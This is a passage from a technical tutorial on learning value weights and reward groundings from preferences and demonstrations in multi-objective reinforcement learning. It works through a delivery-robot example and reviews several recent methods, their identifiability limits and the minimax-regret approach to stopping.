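B's score minus C's is $7w-3$. At $w=0.5$, B scores 6.5 and C scores 6, so under the model, a customer with these weights chooses B with probability 0.62 and C with probability 0.38.

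An algorithm can estimate the weights by maximising the log-likelihood of the observed answers, which is the sum of $\log P$ over all the answers, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to each one. Each answer contributes $(1-P)\,\mathbf d$ to the gradient. At $w=0.5$, observing "B over C" therefore pushes $w$ up with a slope of 2.64, which is $7\times(1-P)$ with $P\approx0.62$. The opposite answer is less probable, so it would push $w$ down with a larger slope of 4.36. The log-likelihood is a concave function of the weights, so the search cannot get stuck at a local peak below the global maximum.

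An ordinary gradient step could make a weight negative or change the sum of the weights. One remedy is to give each value an unrestricted number $\theta_i$ and calculate the weights with the softmax function,

$$w_i=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}},$$

which always produces positive weights that sum to 1. Suppose both numbers start at 0, so that $w=0.5$. By the chain rule, the slope of 2.64 is multiplied by $w(1-w)=0.25$, which gives 0.66 for the speed parameter and −0.66 for the safety parameter. A step of size 0.1 moves them to 0.066 and −0.066. The weight on speed rises to 0.533, and the probability of "B over C" rises from 0.62 to 0.675. The softmax can approach a weight of zero but never reach it, so it can only approximate someone who is indifferent to a value.

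If "B over C" is the only answer, further steps keep raising $w$ towards 1, where A is the best policy. Adding the answer "B over A" prevents this, because the likelihood of the two answers together is highest at $w=4/7$, halfway between B's switching points.

Inconsistent answers can be more informative than consistent ones. If the customer compares B with C a hundred times and picks B 62 times, the best estimate of $w$ is about 0.50, because the rate of disagreement depends on how close the two scores are. Error-free answers would show only that $w$ is above 3/7. The estimate depends on an accurate model of the errors, and even with one, such data may not determine the weights. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) derives bounds on how many noisy comparisons an algorithm needs to approximate the Pareto front.

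### Learning the grounding first

So far we have assumed that the speed and safety of each of the robot's policies are known. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues drop this assumption for a single agent and learn the grounding first and then the weights.

In the first stage, experts compare trajectories on one value at a time. They say which trajectory serves the value better and also by how much, using a number $y$ between 0 and 1. The number comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, but here it measures a degree of preference instead of a probability:

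$$\log\frac{y}{1-y}=A_i(\tau)-A_i(\tau').$$

B's safety is 3 below C's, so an expert comparing them on safety should report $y=0.047$. The answer "C is safer" would also be true if the gap were 0.3, so it doesn't tell us the size of the gap, and we need that size to trade safety against speed in a weighted sum.

A neural network then learns a reward function whose predicted gaps match the reported ones. If a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories in the data, a perfect fit recovers their alignments up to a single added constant, which doesn't affect any ranking. This result covers only those trajectories, but if the reward is a linear function of $p$ known features, comparisons among $p+1$ well-chosen trajectories are enough to determine it everywhere.

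Most people could not report a number like 0.047, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking them to rate each trajectory on a scale and calculating $y$ from the ratings. The scale then becomes the value's unit, so changing the scale changes what the weight means.

The second stage learns the weights from the agent's own choices. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Since the reward for each value is already fixed, only the weights remain. In each round, the algorithm finds a policy for its current weights and compares how often the agent and this policy take each action in each state. If $\mu$ and $\hat\mu$ are the two sets of frequencies and $\lambda$ is the step size, the update is

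$$w_i\leftarrow w_i+\lambda\sum_{s,a}\big(\mu(s,a)-\hat\mu(s,a)\big)R_i(s,a).$$

The sum is the agent's total on value $i$ minus the learned policy's total. If the agent follows B while the current weights lead to C, the agent is 4 units faster and 3 units less safe than predicted, so the weight on speed goes up and the weight on safety goes down.

This method, called maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that the agent acts partly at random, choosing each action with probability proportional to the exponential of the future reward it expects from that action. Two robots with speed weights of 0.45 and 0.70 are indistinguishable if they always choose their best policy, because both always follow B. If they instead choose among the six policies with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores, they choose each policy at different rates, and an observer can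 distinguish them with enough demonstrations.

| Weight on speed | Follows A | Follows B | Follows C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 6% | 36% | 31% |
| 0.70 | 40% | 44% | 7% |

Both robots still choose B most often, but the first robot's next most common choice is C and the second robot's is A. We can infer the difference in their weights from how often each one mistakenly chooses A or C.

### Simulated firefighters and drivers

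Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the two stages on two simulated tasks. Firefighters again sets professionalism against proximity. This version has 1,200 states and 7 actions, and each agent plans 50 actions ahead. In Roadworld, drivers cross the 714-segment Shanghai road network and balance sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The firefighters act partly at random, as the learning method assumes, while the drivers always take the best route for their weights.

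For the first stage, the researchers generated 10,000 comparisons per value in Firefighters and 7,000 in Roadworld, all with exact values of $y$. They trained a network for each value and repeated everything ten times. They then tested whether the learned and true groundings ranked 1,000 random pairs of trajectories the same way under several weight vectors. The rankings matched for all pairs in Roadworld, where each reward is a linear function of the network's inputs, and for 98.7% to 99.5% of pairs in Firefighters, where rewards follow rules that depend on the situation.

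The second stage had to recover six weight vectors in Firefighters and ten in Roadworld. The table shows some of the results with the learned grounding. Its last column gives the share of random pairs that the learned weights and grounding ranked correctly.

| Task | True weights | Learned weights | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters (professionalism, proximity) | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.401, 0.601 | 99.3% |
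| Firefighters | 1, 0 | 1.000, 0.002 | 99.4% |
| Roadworld (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |
| Roadworld | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| Roadworld | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |

In Firefighters, every learned weight was within 0.002 of its true value. In Roadworld, the algorithm gave sustainability a weight of 0.148 for a driver who didn't care about it, but the learned policies still took the same routes as the drivers, apart from ties.

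The researchers attribute the errors to correlated values. Fuel consumption tends to be lower on faster roads, so a route that is good for efficiency is often good for sustainability too, and the algorithm can shift weight from one to the other. The errors fit this explanation. Across the ten weight vectors, the weight on comfort was never off by more than 0.08, while the weight on efficiency was off by as much as 0.22.

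The drivers' consistency probably matters as well. Once the learned policy takes the same routes as the driver, the two sets of frequencies match and the update is zero, so the weights stay wherever they are in the equivalence region. The firefighters' behaviour, however, changes gradually with their weights. Their average professionalism rose by 0.1 to 0.15 with each 0.2 increase in its weight from 0 to 1, so a wrong weight always left a mismatch to correct.

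Both tests favored the method. The algorithm calculated the frequencies from each agent's exact policy, which is equivalent to observing the agent indefinitely, and the firefighters' randomness had exactly the form the algorithm assumes. With a few dozen recordings of a real fire crew, the frequencies would be rough estimates, and the crew's mistakes might follow some other pattern.

### Inferring weights from an outcome

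The update above has to find a new policy every time the weights change. Lu and colleagues avoid this with a method called Dynamic Weight-based Preference Inference. They first train an agent that takes the weights as input. Next they run it with many sets of weights, record the total reward on each objective, and train a second network to predict the weights from these totals. They can then infer a demonstrator's weights in less than a second by feeding the demonstrator's totals into the second network.

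They also wanted the method to cope with imperfect demonstrators. In 75% of the training examples, they made the totals slightly worse by adding unnecessary time steps, so that the network would learn to infer the same weights from a clumsy demonstration as from a skilful one.

One test used a version of the submarine task with ten treasures, each the best target for a known range of weights. Inferred weights counted as correct if they fell in the right range. The method got all ten right, both from optimal demonstrations and from ones with one or two extra steps. Two earlier methods, which retrain an agent for every new guess, got eight or nine right.

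The method inferred a weight of 0.75 for the treasure that is best at weights from 0.51 to 1, and 0.42 for the one that is best from 0.34 to 0.50. Both are in the middle of their range, as expected, because a network trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of all the weights that led to the same outcome. For a delivery robot that always follows B, it would predict about 4/7 if the training weights were evenly spread, whatever the robot's actual weight. The estimate therefore partly reflects the weights that the researchers chose to train on.

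The results were less clear in a task with six objectives, in which an agent collects coloured items beside another agent that wants only the red ones. A cooperative agent had a weight of 0.30 on red items, but the network inferred 0.07 from its optimal demonstrations. It inferred almost the same weights for two other scenarios in which the true weight on red was lower. Overall, the network still came much closer to the true weights than the two earlier methods did.

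All the demonstrations came from trained agents, and the imperfect ones had the same kind of flaw as the training data. A person might make different mistakes, such as heading for the wrong treasure. The method also fails if the first agent's behavior doesn't change with its weights.

### Answers under weights the algorithm supplies

In Pb-MORL, the preference-based method of Mu and colleagues, the algorithm is given the weights and learns the rewards. A teacher sees two short stretches of behaviour and a weight vector, and says which behaviour is better under those weights. For the delivery robot, the teacher might compare B and C with a weight of 0.3 on speed and 0.7 on safety. The algorithm fits the Bradley-Terry model to the answers by adjusting the reward functions instead of the weights. When all the weight is on one value, the teacher compares the behaviours on that value alone, as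 in the first stage of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' method.

The algorithm produces a grounding and a policy for every weight vector, but it doesn't estimate anyone's weights, so a user still has to supply them. The teacher's task would also be hard for a person, who would have to imagine, for example, giving speed a weight of 0.3. In each round of feedback, the algorithm asks the teacher to compare 300 pairs under each of 10 weight vectors, for a total of 3,000 questions. In the experiments, a program answered them without error by calculating the true weighted rewards.

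Mu and colleagues compared their preference-based method with an "oracle", Envelope Q-learning trained on the true rewards. On three standard tasks, the two had similar expected utility. On a task with rare rewards, in which an agent gathers gold and gems while avoiding enemies, the learned rewards led to a lower hypervolume than the true rewards. On two more realistic tasks, managing an energy store and driving on a motorway, their method had higher expected utility than the oracle.

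This last result probably arose because the learned rewards were easier to learn from, since the teacher's answers contain no information that the true rewards lack. On the motorway, the oracle's performance fell sharply early in training and recovered slowly, perhaps because it learned to drive fast before it learned to avoid collisions. The "oracle" is just another learning algorithm, so outperforming it doesn't show that preferences are better than true rewards in general.

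*LEMUR* (2026) learns the objectives without the hypothetical weights, using feedback from several teachers with conflicting preferences. It also learns policies that balance the objectives. Most of its teachers are also programs, but a small experiment with people suggests that the approach is feasible with human feedback.

### Fitting weights and moving along the front

*Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration (Student Abstract)* (Liu, Kong and Zhang, AAAI 2026) combines weight learning with a search for the policy that matches the weights. A language model writes several reward functions for a robot task, such as one for efficiency and one for stability. The robot first learns a policy with equal weights on all of them. The algorithm then fits the weights, which are non-negative and sum to 1, to human preferences and adapts the policy to the new weights. It repeats these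 two steps as more preferences arrive.

As the weights change, ordinary updates may move the policy off the Pareto front. At each update, the algorithm therefore combines a direction that raises the newly weighted reward with one that runs along the front from the current policy. A direction along the front makes sense for a robot arm with continuous movements, whose front may be a smooth curve, but the delivery robot's front has a corner at B, where no single direction runs along it.

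Liu, Kong and Zhang tested the method on four simulated tasks: unlocking a door, opening a window, opening a cabinet and picking up household objects. On the first two, it nearly matched the success rate of a policy trained on expert-designed rewards, and on the cabinet task it did better. But success rates don't measure whether the learned weights match anyone's priorities, such as how much speed a person would give up for smoother movements. And if the language model leaves out something the person cares about, no choice of weights can add it.

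Demonstrations can also produce a range of policies without an estimate of anyone's weights. Kim, Yoo and Woo (2024), in *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation*, start with recordings of two experts who have different priorities, such as a fast driver and an economical one. Mixing the recordings in different proportions and imitating the mixture tends to give poor compromises, much as choosing at random between A and D gives the delivery robot a worse average than E. Kim and colleagues instead infer a reward function for each expert and then a series of reward functions in between, keeping each new function at a set distance from the previous two. A user can choose from the resulting policies a compromise that neither expert demonstrated. On a simulated car task, these policies had a hypervolume of 5.37, compared with 5.01 for the best competing method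 and 6.06 for policies trained on the true rewards. Combining the policies in a single network raised this to 5.89.

### What demonstrations leave open and comparisons miss

An optimal demonstration shows which option is best but little about the others. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of an agent that always chooses action a over b and c. Any reward function that ranks a highest is consistent with this behaviour, even if it ranks b and c in the wrong order. They therefore learn the grounding from comparisons, which can include bad trajectories as well as good ones.

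Demonstrations are more useful once the grounding is known. If nothing is known about the robot's six policies, seeing it choose B settles only the five comparisons that involve B. If each policy's speed and safety are known, the same choice puts $w$ between 3/7 and 5/7, which settles 10 of the 15 comparisons. The other five, such as A against C, have switching points inside that range. This helps explain how the weights learned in Roadworld ranked at least 95% of random pairs correctly even though the algorithm had seen only optimal driving.

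Comparisons have the opposite weakness, because they can cover many trajectories and still leave out the ones needed to choose the right policy. Suppose a customer with a weight of 0.9 on speed compares every pair among B, C, D, E and F but never sees A, perhaps because the robot has not yet learned to go that fast. A weight of 0.70 fits all ten answers. A robot that learns this weight follows B, although A is best for this customer.

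Errors in the grounding can do more harm. Suppose a customer weights speed and safety equally, no comparison includes F, and the learned model puts F's speed at 10 instead of 3. The model still predicts every answer in the data correctly, but it scores F at 7, above B's 6.5, so the robot chooses F, whose true score is 3.5. An agent that chooses the option with the highest predicted score will tend to act on such errors, because overrating an option makes it more likely to be chosen.

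Mu and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on too few preferences can overfit them and lead to poor policies. Their algorithm collects preferences throughout training, draws the comparisons from behaviour close to the current policy, and recalculates the rewards of old experience whenever the reward model changes. If the delivery robot started to follow F, F would soon appear in a comparison, and a single answer preferring B would begin to correct the error.

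## What preference data can and cannot determine about the weights

More answers correct some errors in the learned weights, but others remain no matter how many answers an algorithm collects. Suppose a customer of the delivery robot compares E with F a million times. E is 2 units better than F on both speed and safety, so E's score is 2 higher at every weight. Under the Bradley-Terry model, every customer picks E 88% of the time, so the algorithm can't learn from these answers how this customer trades speed against safety.

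### Directions that no comparison tests

Take the grounding as known, and suppose the customer has compared each pair so often that the choice probabilities are exact. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of each choice equal $\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf d_k$, where $\mathbf d_k$ is the difference between the two trajectories' alignments in comparison $k$. A second weight vector $\mathbf w+\mathbf u$ fits equally well if

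$$\mathbf u\cdot\mathbf d_k=0\quad\text{for every comparison }k.$$

The answers therefore determine the weights only along directions in which the compared trajectories differ. If the $m$ weights can be any numbers, they are unique only if the matrix whose rows are the vectors $\mathbf d_k$ has rank $m$. If the weights must sum to 1, the entries of $\mathbf u$ must sum to 0, so it is enough for the matrix to have rank $m$ after adding the row $(1,\dots,1)$.

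With two values, a single pair determines the weight unless its difference is a multiple of (1, 1). B minus C is (4, −3), so the log-odds are $7w-3$ and only one weight matches the data. E minus F is (2, 2), so the log-odds are 2 at every weight.

With three values, the condition also fails when two values always rise and fall together by the same amount. Moving weight from one to the other then changes no comparison, so the answers determine only the sum of the two weights. Sustainability and efficiency in Roadworld come close to this case.

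A pair can also meet the condition and still give little information about the weights. If the true weight on speed is 0.5, a hundred comparisons of B with C estimate it with a standard error of about 0.03. With a hundred comparisons of B with F, the standard error is about 0.12, because B wins 95% of the time and the gap between the scores changes less with the weight. Reaching the same precision with B and F would take about 16 times as many comparisons.

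### Noise mixes with the size of the weights

These calculations assume that one knows how noisy the customer is. A more general model multiplies the score difference by a number $\eta$, which is large for a consistent customer and small for an erratic one:

$$P(\tau\succ\tau')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta\,\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf d}}.$$

Only the product $\eta\mathbf w$ appears in the formula. If a customer picks B over C about 62% of the time, we can infer only that $\eta(7w-3)=0.5$, which many combinations of $\eta$ and $w$ satisfy.

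| $\eta$ | Weight on speed | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | B |
| 1 | 0.50 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | B |
| 0.2 | 0.79 | A |
| 0.125 | 1.00 | A |

The customer may be fairly consistent and almost indifferent between B and C, or may care only about speed and choose carelessly.

Comparing E with F can separate the two explanations, although it can't determine the weight on its own. The log-odds of picking E over F are $2\eta$ at every weight, so this comparison measures only the noise. If the customer picks E 88% of the time, $\eta$ is 1 and the weight on speed is 0.50. If the customer picks E 60% of the time, $\eta$ is about 0.2 and the weight is about 0.79.

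If the difference vectors have rank $m$, the data determine the vector $\eta\mathbf w$. Because the weights sum to 1, the entries of this vector sum to $\eta$, and dividing by that sum gives the weights. This assumes that $\eta$ is the same for every question. If a customer took more care over close choices than over easy ones, the estimated weights would differ from the customer's true weights.

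### How many answers are enough

In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, Cherukuri and Lala claim that the number of comparisons needed to bring the error in the weights below $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, grows no faster than

$$\frac{m\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

They assume that the difference vectors span all $m$ dimensions and have bounded length, and that people answer according to the model above. They acknowledge that the vectors may not span all $m$ dimensions when people compare only similar trajectories, and suggest choosing the questions actively. Despite the title, their method takes the reward vectors as given and estimates only the weights.

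The proof does not support the stated rate. It first shows that $N$ answers determine the average prediction loss to within an error proportional to $1/\sqrt N$. It then uses the curvature of the loss to convert this into an error in the weights, which is proportional to the square root of the error in the loss. An error of $\varepsilon$ in the weights therefore requires an error of about $\varepsilon^2$ in the loss, which takes a number of answers proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$. By this argument, halving the error in the weights would take 16 times as many answers, not 4 times as many as stated in the theorem. The stated rate is still plausible, since the standard errors in the delivery example shrink as $1/\sqrt N$, but proving it requires a sharper argument.

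The proof also assumes that the loss curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. This amount can be very small even if the difference vectors span the space, because they can point in nearly the same direction. If the difference vectors have length at most $B$, the curvature in the flattest direction is at most $\eta^2B^2/(4m)$, where $m$ is the number of values, so the "constant" in the bound gets worse as $m$ grows.

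A second theorem, about the Pareto front, is too broad. According to it, every trajectory on the true front has a counterpart in the estimated set, with a score within $\varepsilon$ at all the inferred weights. If a customer has a weight of 0.5 and the algorithm infers it accurately, the estimated set contains only B, which scores 6.5. A is also on the front but scores 5, so it has no such counterpart. The theorem can hold only for the part of the front that the customer's weights select. If the rewards are known, the rest can be found without preferences.

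Cherukuri and Lala also claim that no algorithm can learn the weights with fewer than about $m/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. They construct two nearly identical weight vectors and count the answers needed to tell them apart when questions are drawn at random from a list of $m-1$ pairs. Their calculation mistakenly sets one weight to zero after defining it as $\sin\varepsilon$. With this corrected, the count still holds for small $\varepsilon$, because only one pair on the list separates the two vectors well. But the argument doesn't cover every algorithm, because one that chose its own questions could ask about that pair every time and would need only about $1/\varepsilon^2$ answers.

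The experiments are small and simulated. In one, a thermostat balances energy use against comfort, with true weights of 0.3 and 0.7. Over 20 runs, the average estimate was 0.232 and 0.768. In a comparison over 10 runs, the total error in the two weights averaged 0.136, compared with 0.139 for ordinary logistic regression. The method returns a range of weight vectors instead of one, so it finds several policies. But when the data come from a single simulated person with fixed weights, that range reflects uncertainty about the estimate.

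### Learning the grounding as well

If the rewards are also unknown, overall preferences determine much less about the weights. An algorithm can rescale one value's reward and adjust its weight to compensate, as with a change of units. If it halves the robot's speed figures and doubles the ratio of the speed weight to the safety weight, equal weights become 2/3 for speed and 1/3 for safety. Every score is then 2/3 of what it was, so their order stays the same. Raising $\eta$ from 1 to 1.5 keeps the probabilities of the answers the same too.

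Overall preferences can't even determine which reward belongs to which value. An algorithm could store the customer's total score under the name "safety", give it all the weight, and predict every answer perfectly. Comparisons on one value at a time rule this out, but how much they determine depends on the form of the answer.

Error-free answers about which trajectory is safer only rank the trajectories by safety. The answers would be the same if D's safety were 14 instead of 9, since D is the safest policy either way. With equal weights, D would then score 7 and beat B.

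The graded answers of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also fix the gaps, as their Proposition 1 shows. A learned reward that minimises the loss must reproduce every answer exactly, so it must reproduce every difference in alignment:

$$\hat A_i(\tau)-\hat A_i(\tau')=A_i(\tau)-A_i(\tau').$$

Rearranging this shows that the learned alignment is off by the same amount for both trajectories. It is also off by that amount for any third trajectory compared with either of them. Repeating this argument along a chain of comparisons extends the result to the whole dataset.

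Without the chain, the error can differ between groups. Suppose the safety experts compare A, B and F with one another, and C, D and E with one another, but never compare policies across the two groups. An algorithm could then put the safety of C, D and E 2 units too low and still fit every answer. A customer with a weight of 0.4 on speed should get C, which scores 6.4. With the faulty grounding, C scores only 5.2, so the robot follows B, which scores 6.2.

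An error that is the same for every trajectory does no harm. By Proposition 2, a learned grounding gives the right ranking at all weights if

$$\mathbf A(\tau)=b\,\hat{\mathbf A}(\tau)+\mathbf K$$

with one positive number $b$ for all the values, because the true score is then $b$ times the learned score plus the constant $\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf K$. Proposition 1 meets this condition with $b=1$, but only because every expert uses the same logistic scale.

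Real experts might not all share the same $b$. Suppose the safety experts answer more cautiously, so that a gap of 3 units moves them only as far as a gap of 1 should. When they compare B with C on safety, they report 0.27 instead of 0.047. The learned safety scores are then a third of the true ones, while the speed scores are correct, so no single $b$ fits both sets of answers.

If an algorithm infers the weights from the customer's overall choices using this grounding, it can compensate. For a customer whose true weights are equal, it infers 0.25 for speed and 0.75 for safety, and the robot correctly follows B. If the customer instead states equal weights, the robot scores A at 5 and B at 4.83, so it follows A.

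### Letting experts answer "incomparable"

Asking experts about one value at a time gives them more work. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) studies how much an algorithm can learn about several objectives from overall comparisons alone, if experts may decline to choose. An expert who sees two trajectories can prefer the first, prefer the second, call them equally good, or call them incomparable because each is better in some respect.

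Researchers usually discard a comparison when the expert won't choose. Drago and colleagues treat the refusal as a sign that the objectives conflict. They cite evidence from psychology that people put off decisions more often when the options conflict, and that people who are allowed to defer choose more consistently than people who have to choose.

Their model extends Bradley-Terry. Let $\boldsymbol\delta$ be the list of differences between the two trajectories on $m$ objectives, and let $\bar\delta$ be their average. Each answer has a score:

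- prefer the first: $\tfrac12\sum_i\delta_i$
- prefer the second: $-\tfrac12\sum_i\delta_i$
- equally good: $\alpha$
- incomparable: $\gamma\sqrt{\sum_i(\delta_i-\bar\delta)^2}+\beta$

The probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. The square root term measures how unequal the differences are across objectives, so it is large when one objective gains and another loses. With one objective and only the first two answers allowed, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

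Suppose a customer's two objectives are the robot's speed and safety figures, with $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0$ and $\gamma=0.5$.

| Pair | Prefers the first | Prefers the second | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E and F | 73% | 1% | 16% | 10% |
| B and F | 78% | under 1% | 6% | 16% |
| B and C | 10% | 4% | 10% | 75% |

The customer usually calls B and C incomparable, because B is 4 units faster but 3 units less safe. The customer also calls B and F incomparable 16% of the time, even though B is better on both objectives, because B's lead is larger on one objective than on the other. The researchers require "incomparable" to be the most likely answer when the conflict between two trajectories is extreme, and never more likely than a clear preference when one trajectory is better on every objective. With more than three objectives, no setting of $\gamma$ meets both requirements.

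The model has no separate weights. A clear preference depends on the unweighted sum of the objectives, so each objective's scale includes its importance to the expert.

### What these answers recover with two objectives

Drago and colleagues ask which reward functions would produce exactly the same answers. They assume each objective is linear in $k$ known features of a trajectory and the comparisons are varied enough. Because the spread of the differences involves squares and products of features, the comparisons must cover at least $k(k+1)/2$ different feature differences. With 10 features, that means 55 differences, while ordinary Bradley-Terry needs 10.

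Every probability in the model depends on $\boldsymbol\delta$ only through its sum and its spread. Preference data fully determine the sum, but $\gamma$ multiplies the spread, so doubling $\gamma$ and halving the spread leaves every probability unchanged. An algorithm therefore has to assume a value for $\gamma$. The learned conflict between the objectives is then $c$ times the true conflict, where $c$ is the true $\gamma$ divided by the assumed one.

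With two objectives, the only other ambiguity is which one is speed and which is safety. A designer could settle that by asking which of B and C is faster. The scale factor is harder to remove. If the true $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the algorithm assumes 1, then $c=0.5$, and the algorithm learns the following rewards.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned speed | 7.5 | 7.25 | 5 | 2.25 | 5.25 | 3.25 |
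| Learned safety | 2.5 | 5.75 | 7 | 6.75 | 5.75 | 3.75 |

Each policy's total is correct, but its two figures have moved closer together. C now dominates D, so D is no longer on the Pareto front.

The same distortion affects the weights. A designer who applies a weight vector $\mathbf w$ to the learned rewards is in effect applying a different vector $\tilde{\mathbf w}$ to the true ones. With two objectives,

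$$\tilde w=\tfrac12+c\,\big(w-\tfrac12\big).$$

When $c=0.5$, moving $w$ from 0 to 1 moves the effective weight only from 0.25 to 0.75. The robot starts with policy C, switches to B at about $w=0.36$, and switches to A at about $w=0.93$. It never reaches D, which needs an effective weight below 0.2.

At $w=1/2$ the two weights agree for every $c$, so the algorithm recovers the policy that is best under equal weights. The expert also prefers this policy most, because the scales already include the expert's priorities. The ambiguity matters only to someone who wants to offer other trade-offs.

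For two objectives and $c\le1$, Drago and colleagues prove that every policy that is best for some weights on the learned rewards is also best for some weights on the true ones. The algorithm may miss part of the front, but it won't include policies that aren't on it. They therefore advise choosing a high value for $\gamma$, which requires some upper limit on the true value. If the assumed $\gamma$ were half the true one, $c$ would be 2, and a weight of 0 on speed would become an effective weight of −0.5, so the robot would be rewarded for being slow.

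### Rotations with three or more objectives

With three objectives, different conflicts can have the same sum and the same spread. Suppose one trajectory is 1 unit faster than another, equally safe and 1 unit less comfortable. The differences (1, 0, −1) sum to 0 and have a spread of $\sqrt2$. The differences (1.15, −0.58, −0.58) have the same sum and spread, but they describe a trajectory that is faster and both less safe and less comfortable.

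An algorithm can rotate all the outcome vectors together around the line on which the three objectives are equal, although it can't change one comparison in isolation. The rotation preserves the sum and spread of each vector's components, so every answer remains as likely as it was before. Infinitely many rotations do this, and more data of the same kind can't distinguish between them.

If $U$ is the unknown rotation, written as a matrix, the effective weights are

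$$\tilde{\mathbf w}=\tfrac1m\mathbf 1+c\,U^{\top}\big(\mathbf w-\tfrac1m\mathbf 1\big).$$

The second term vanishes when all the weights equal $1/m$, so the algorithm still recovers the expert's preferred policy. When the weights are unequal, the effective weights may point in a very different direction. For example, with $c=1$ and a half-turn, putting all the weight on the first learned objective gives effective weights of −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3, so a designer who asks for speed gets a robot that gives up speed for safety and comfort.

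The possible weights for three objectives form a triangle, and the Pareto guarantee depends on how far the weights are from its centre. Inside the largest circle that fits in the triangle, which covers about 60% of it, no rotation can make an effective weight negative, so every policy the algorithm finds is Pareto-optimal. Outside the circle the guarantee is weaker, but even at a corner with $c=1$, no other policy can be better on all three objectives by more than a quarter of the largest range of any objective. If $c$ is at most 1/2, no other policy can be better on all three, but the algorithm explores less of the front. Drago and colleagues consider their own identifiability guarantees vacuous beyond three objectives.

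These results assume that the algorithm has learned the exact distribution of answers. With a finite number of comparisons $N$, the bound on the error in that distribution shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ if the algorithm finds the best possible fit. Finding that fit is hard to ensure because no model that meets the researchers' basic requirements for several objectives has a convex loss. A search that stops at a local optimum may keep an extra error that more data don't remove, and the bound on this extra error grows with the share of "incomparable" answers. The researchers give a procedure that finds the global optimum for two objectives, but the problem is open for three.

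Drago and colleagues note that Mu and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by giving the teacher a weight vector with each question. The weights provide the information missing from comparisons alone, but make the questions harder to answer. The four-answer method is easier for experts, but it relies on them answering "incomparable" because of a real conflict, not because the question confused them.

### Ambiguities that leave the policy unchanged

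A robot doesn't need the exact weights if one policy is best at every weight vector that fits the data. If the noise level is unknown, the customer who picks B over C 62% of the time could have any weight on speed above 3/7. Those answers are enough to choose a policy for a robot that can't use A, because B is best over that whole range, but not for a robot that can, because A is best above 5/7.

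The errors that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues found in the Roadworld weights were harmless in that they did not change the routes. But the least accurate weights misranked 5% of random pairs of trajectories, and a road closure could force a driver to choose between the two trajectories in one of those pairs.

Doubling all of an agent's scores doesn't change which policy is best, but it does change how often an agent that acts partly at random, as the simulated firefighters do, follows that policy. With equal weights and only B and C to choose from, one of these robots follows B 62% of the time, or 73% if its scores are doubled.

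Adding a constant to every trajectory's alignment is harmless too, but adding a constant to the reward for every step may not be. In the Firefighters data, every trajectory has 50 steps, so an extra 0.1 per step would add 5 to every total and leave every comparison unchanged. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues limited the network's output to the true range of the rewards, and they credit this limit with keeping the learned rewards on the original scale. Without it, the extra 0.1 would do no harm while every episode lasted 50 steps, but in a task that ended when the fire was out, it would reward the agent for each extra step it let the fire burn.

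## Finding the weights that matter for a given set of comparisons

Before asking a customer another question, a learner needs to check whether the weights that still fit the answers would lead to different behaviour and, if so, how much worse the outcome could be if it chose the wrong ones. An algorithm can compute both from the answers and the outcomes of the available policies.

### From answers to surviving policies

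Suppose the designer knows the grounding and the customer makes no mistakes. The procedure then has five steps.

1. Find the weights that agree with every answer so far.
2. Overlay the equivalence regions, the sets of weights that share a best policy.
3. List the policies whose regions overlap the remaining weights.
4. Ask the question that best separates those policies.
5. Stop when one policy remains, or when the worst loss from choosing among the rest is small enough to accept.

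A customer of the delivery robot prefers B to D and C to A. B beats D when $5+3w>9-9w$, so $w$ is above 1/3. C beats A when $8-4w>10w$, so $w$ is below 4/7. The range from 1/3 to 4/7 overlaps only the regions of C (1/5 to 3/7) and B (3/7 to 5/7). If the customer then prefers B to C, $w$ must be between 3/7 and 4/7, and B is the only policy left. Further questions could narrow this range to a single number, but the robot would still follow B.

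With more values, the range becomes a many-sided region that is hard to draw, but the linear program that finds weights to make a chosen policy optimal can do the same test. Each answer $k$ adds the constraint $\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf d_k\ge0$, and the policy remains a candidate if its largest possible margin over the best other policy is still above zero. Only policies in a convex coverage set need to be tested.

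### The cost of stopping early

Before the customer compares B with C, the robot can already choose one of them and accept some risk.

| Policy followed | Worst remaining weight | Its score there | Best score there | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1/3 | 6.00 | 6.67 (C) | 0.67 |
| C | 4/7 | 5.71 | 6.71 (B) | 1.00 |

Checking the two ends of the range is enough to find the largest loss, because the loss from following a fixed policy is a convex function of $w$. A designer who can tolerate a loss of 0.7 can therefore stop after two answers and choose B.

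Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use this worst-case loss both to choose a policy and to decide when to stop asking. If $W$ is the set of weights that are still possible, their criterion, minimax regret, is

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\mathbf w\in W}\Big[\max_{\pi'}\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf v(\pi')-\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf v(\pi)\Big].$$

The bracket contains the utility loss of $\pi$ at weights $\mathbf w$. Regan and Boutilier allow randomised policies, which can lower the worst case. If the robot follows B with probability 0.6 and C otherwise, its expected loss is 0.4 at both ends of the range, so a designer with a tolerance of 0.5 could stop too.

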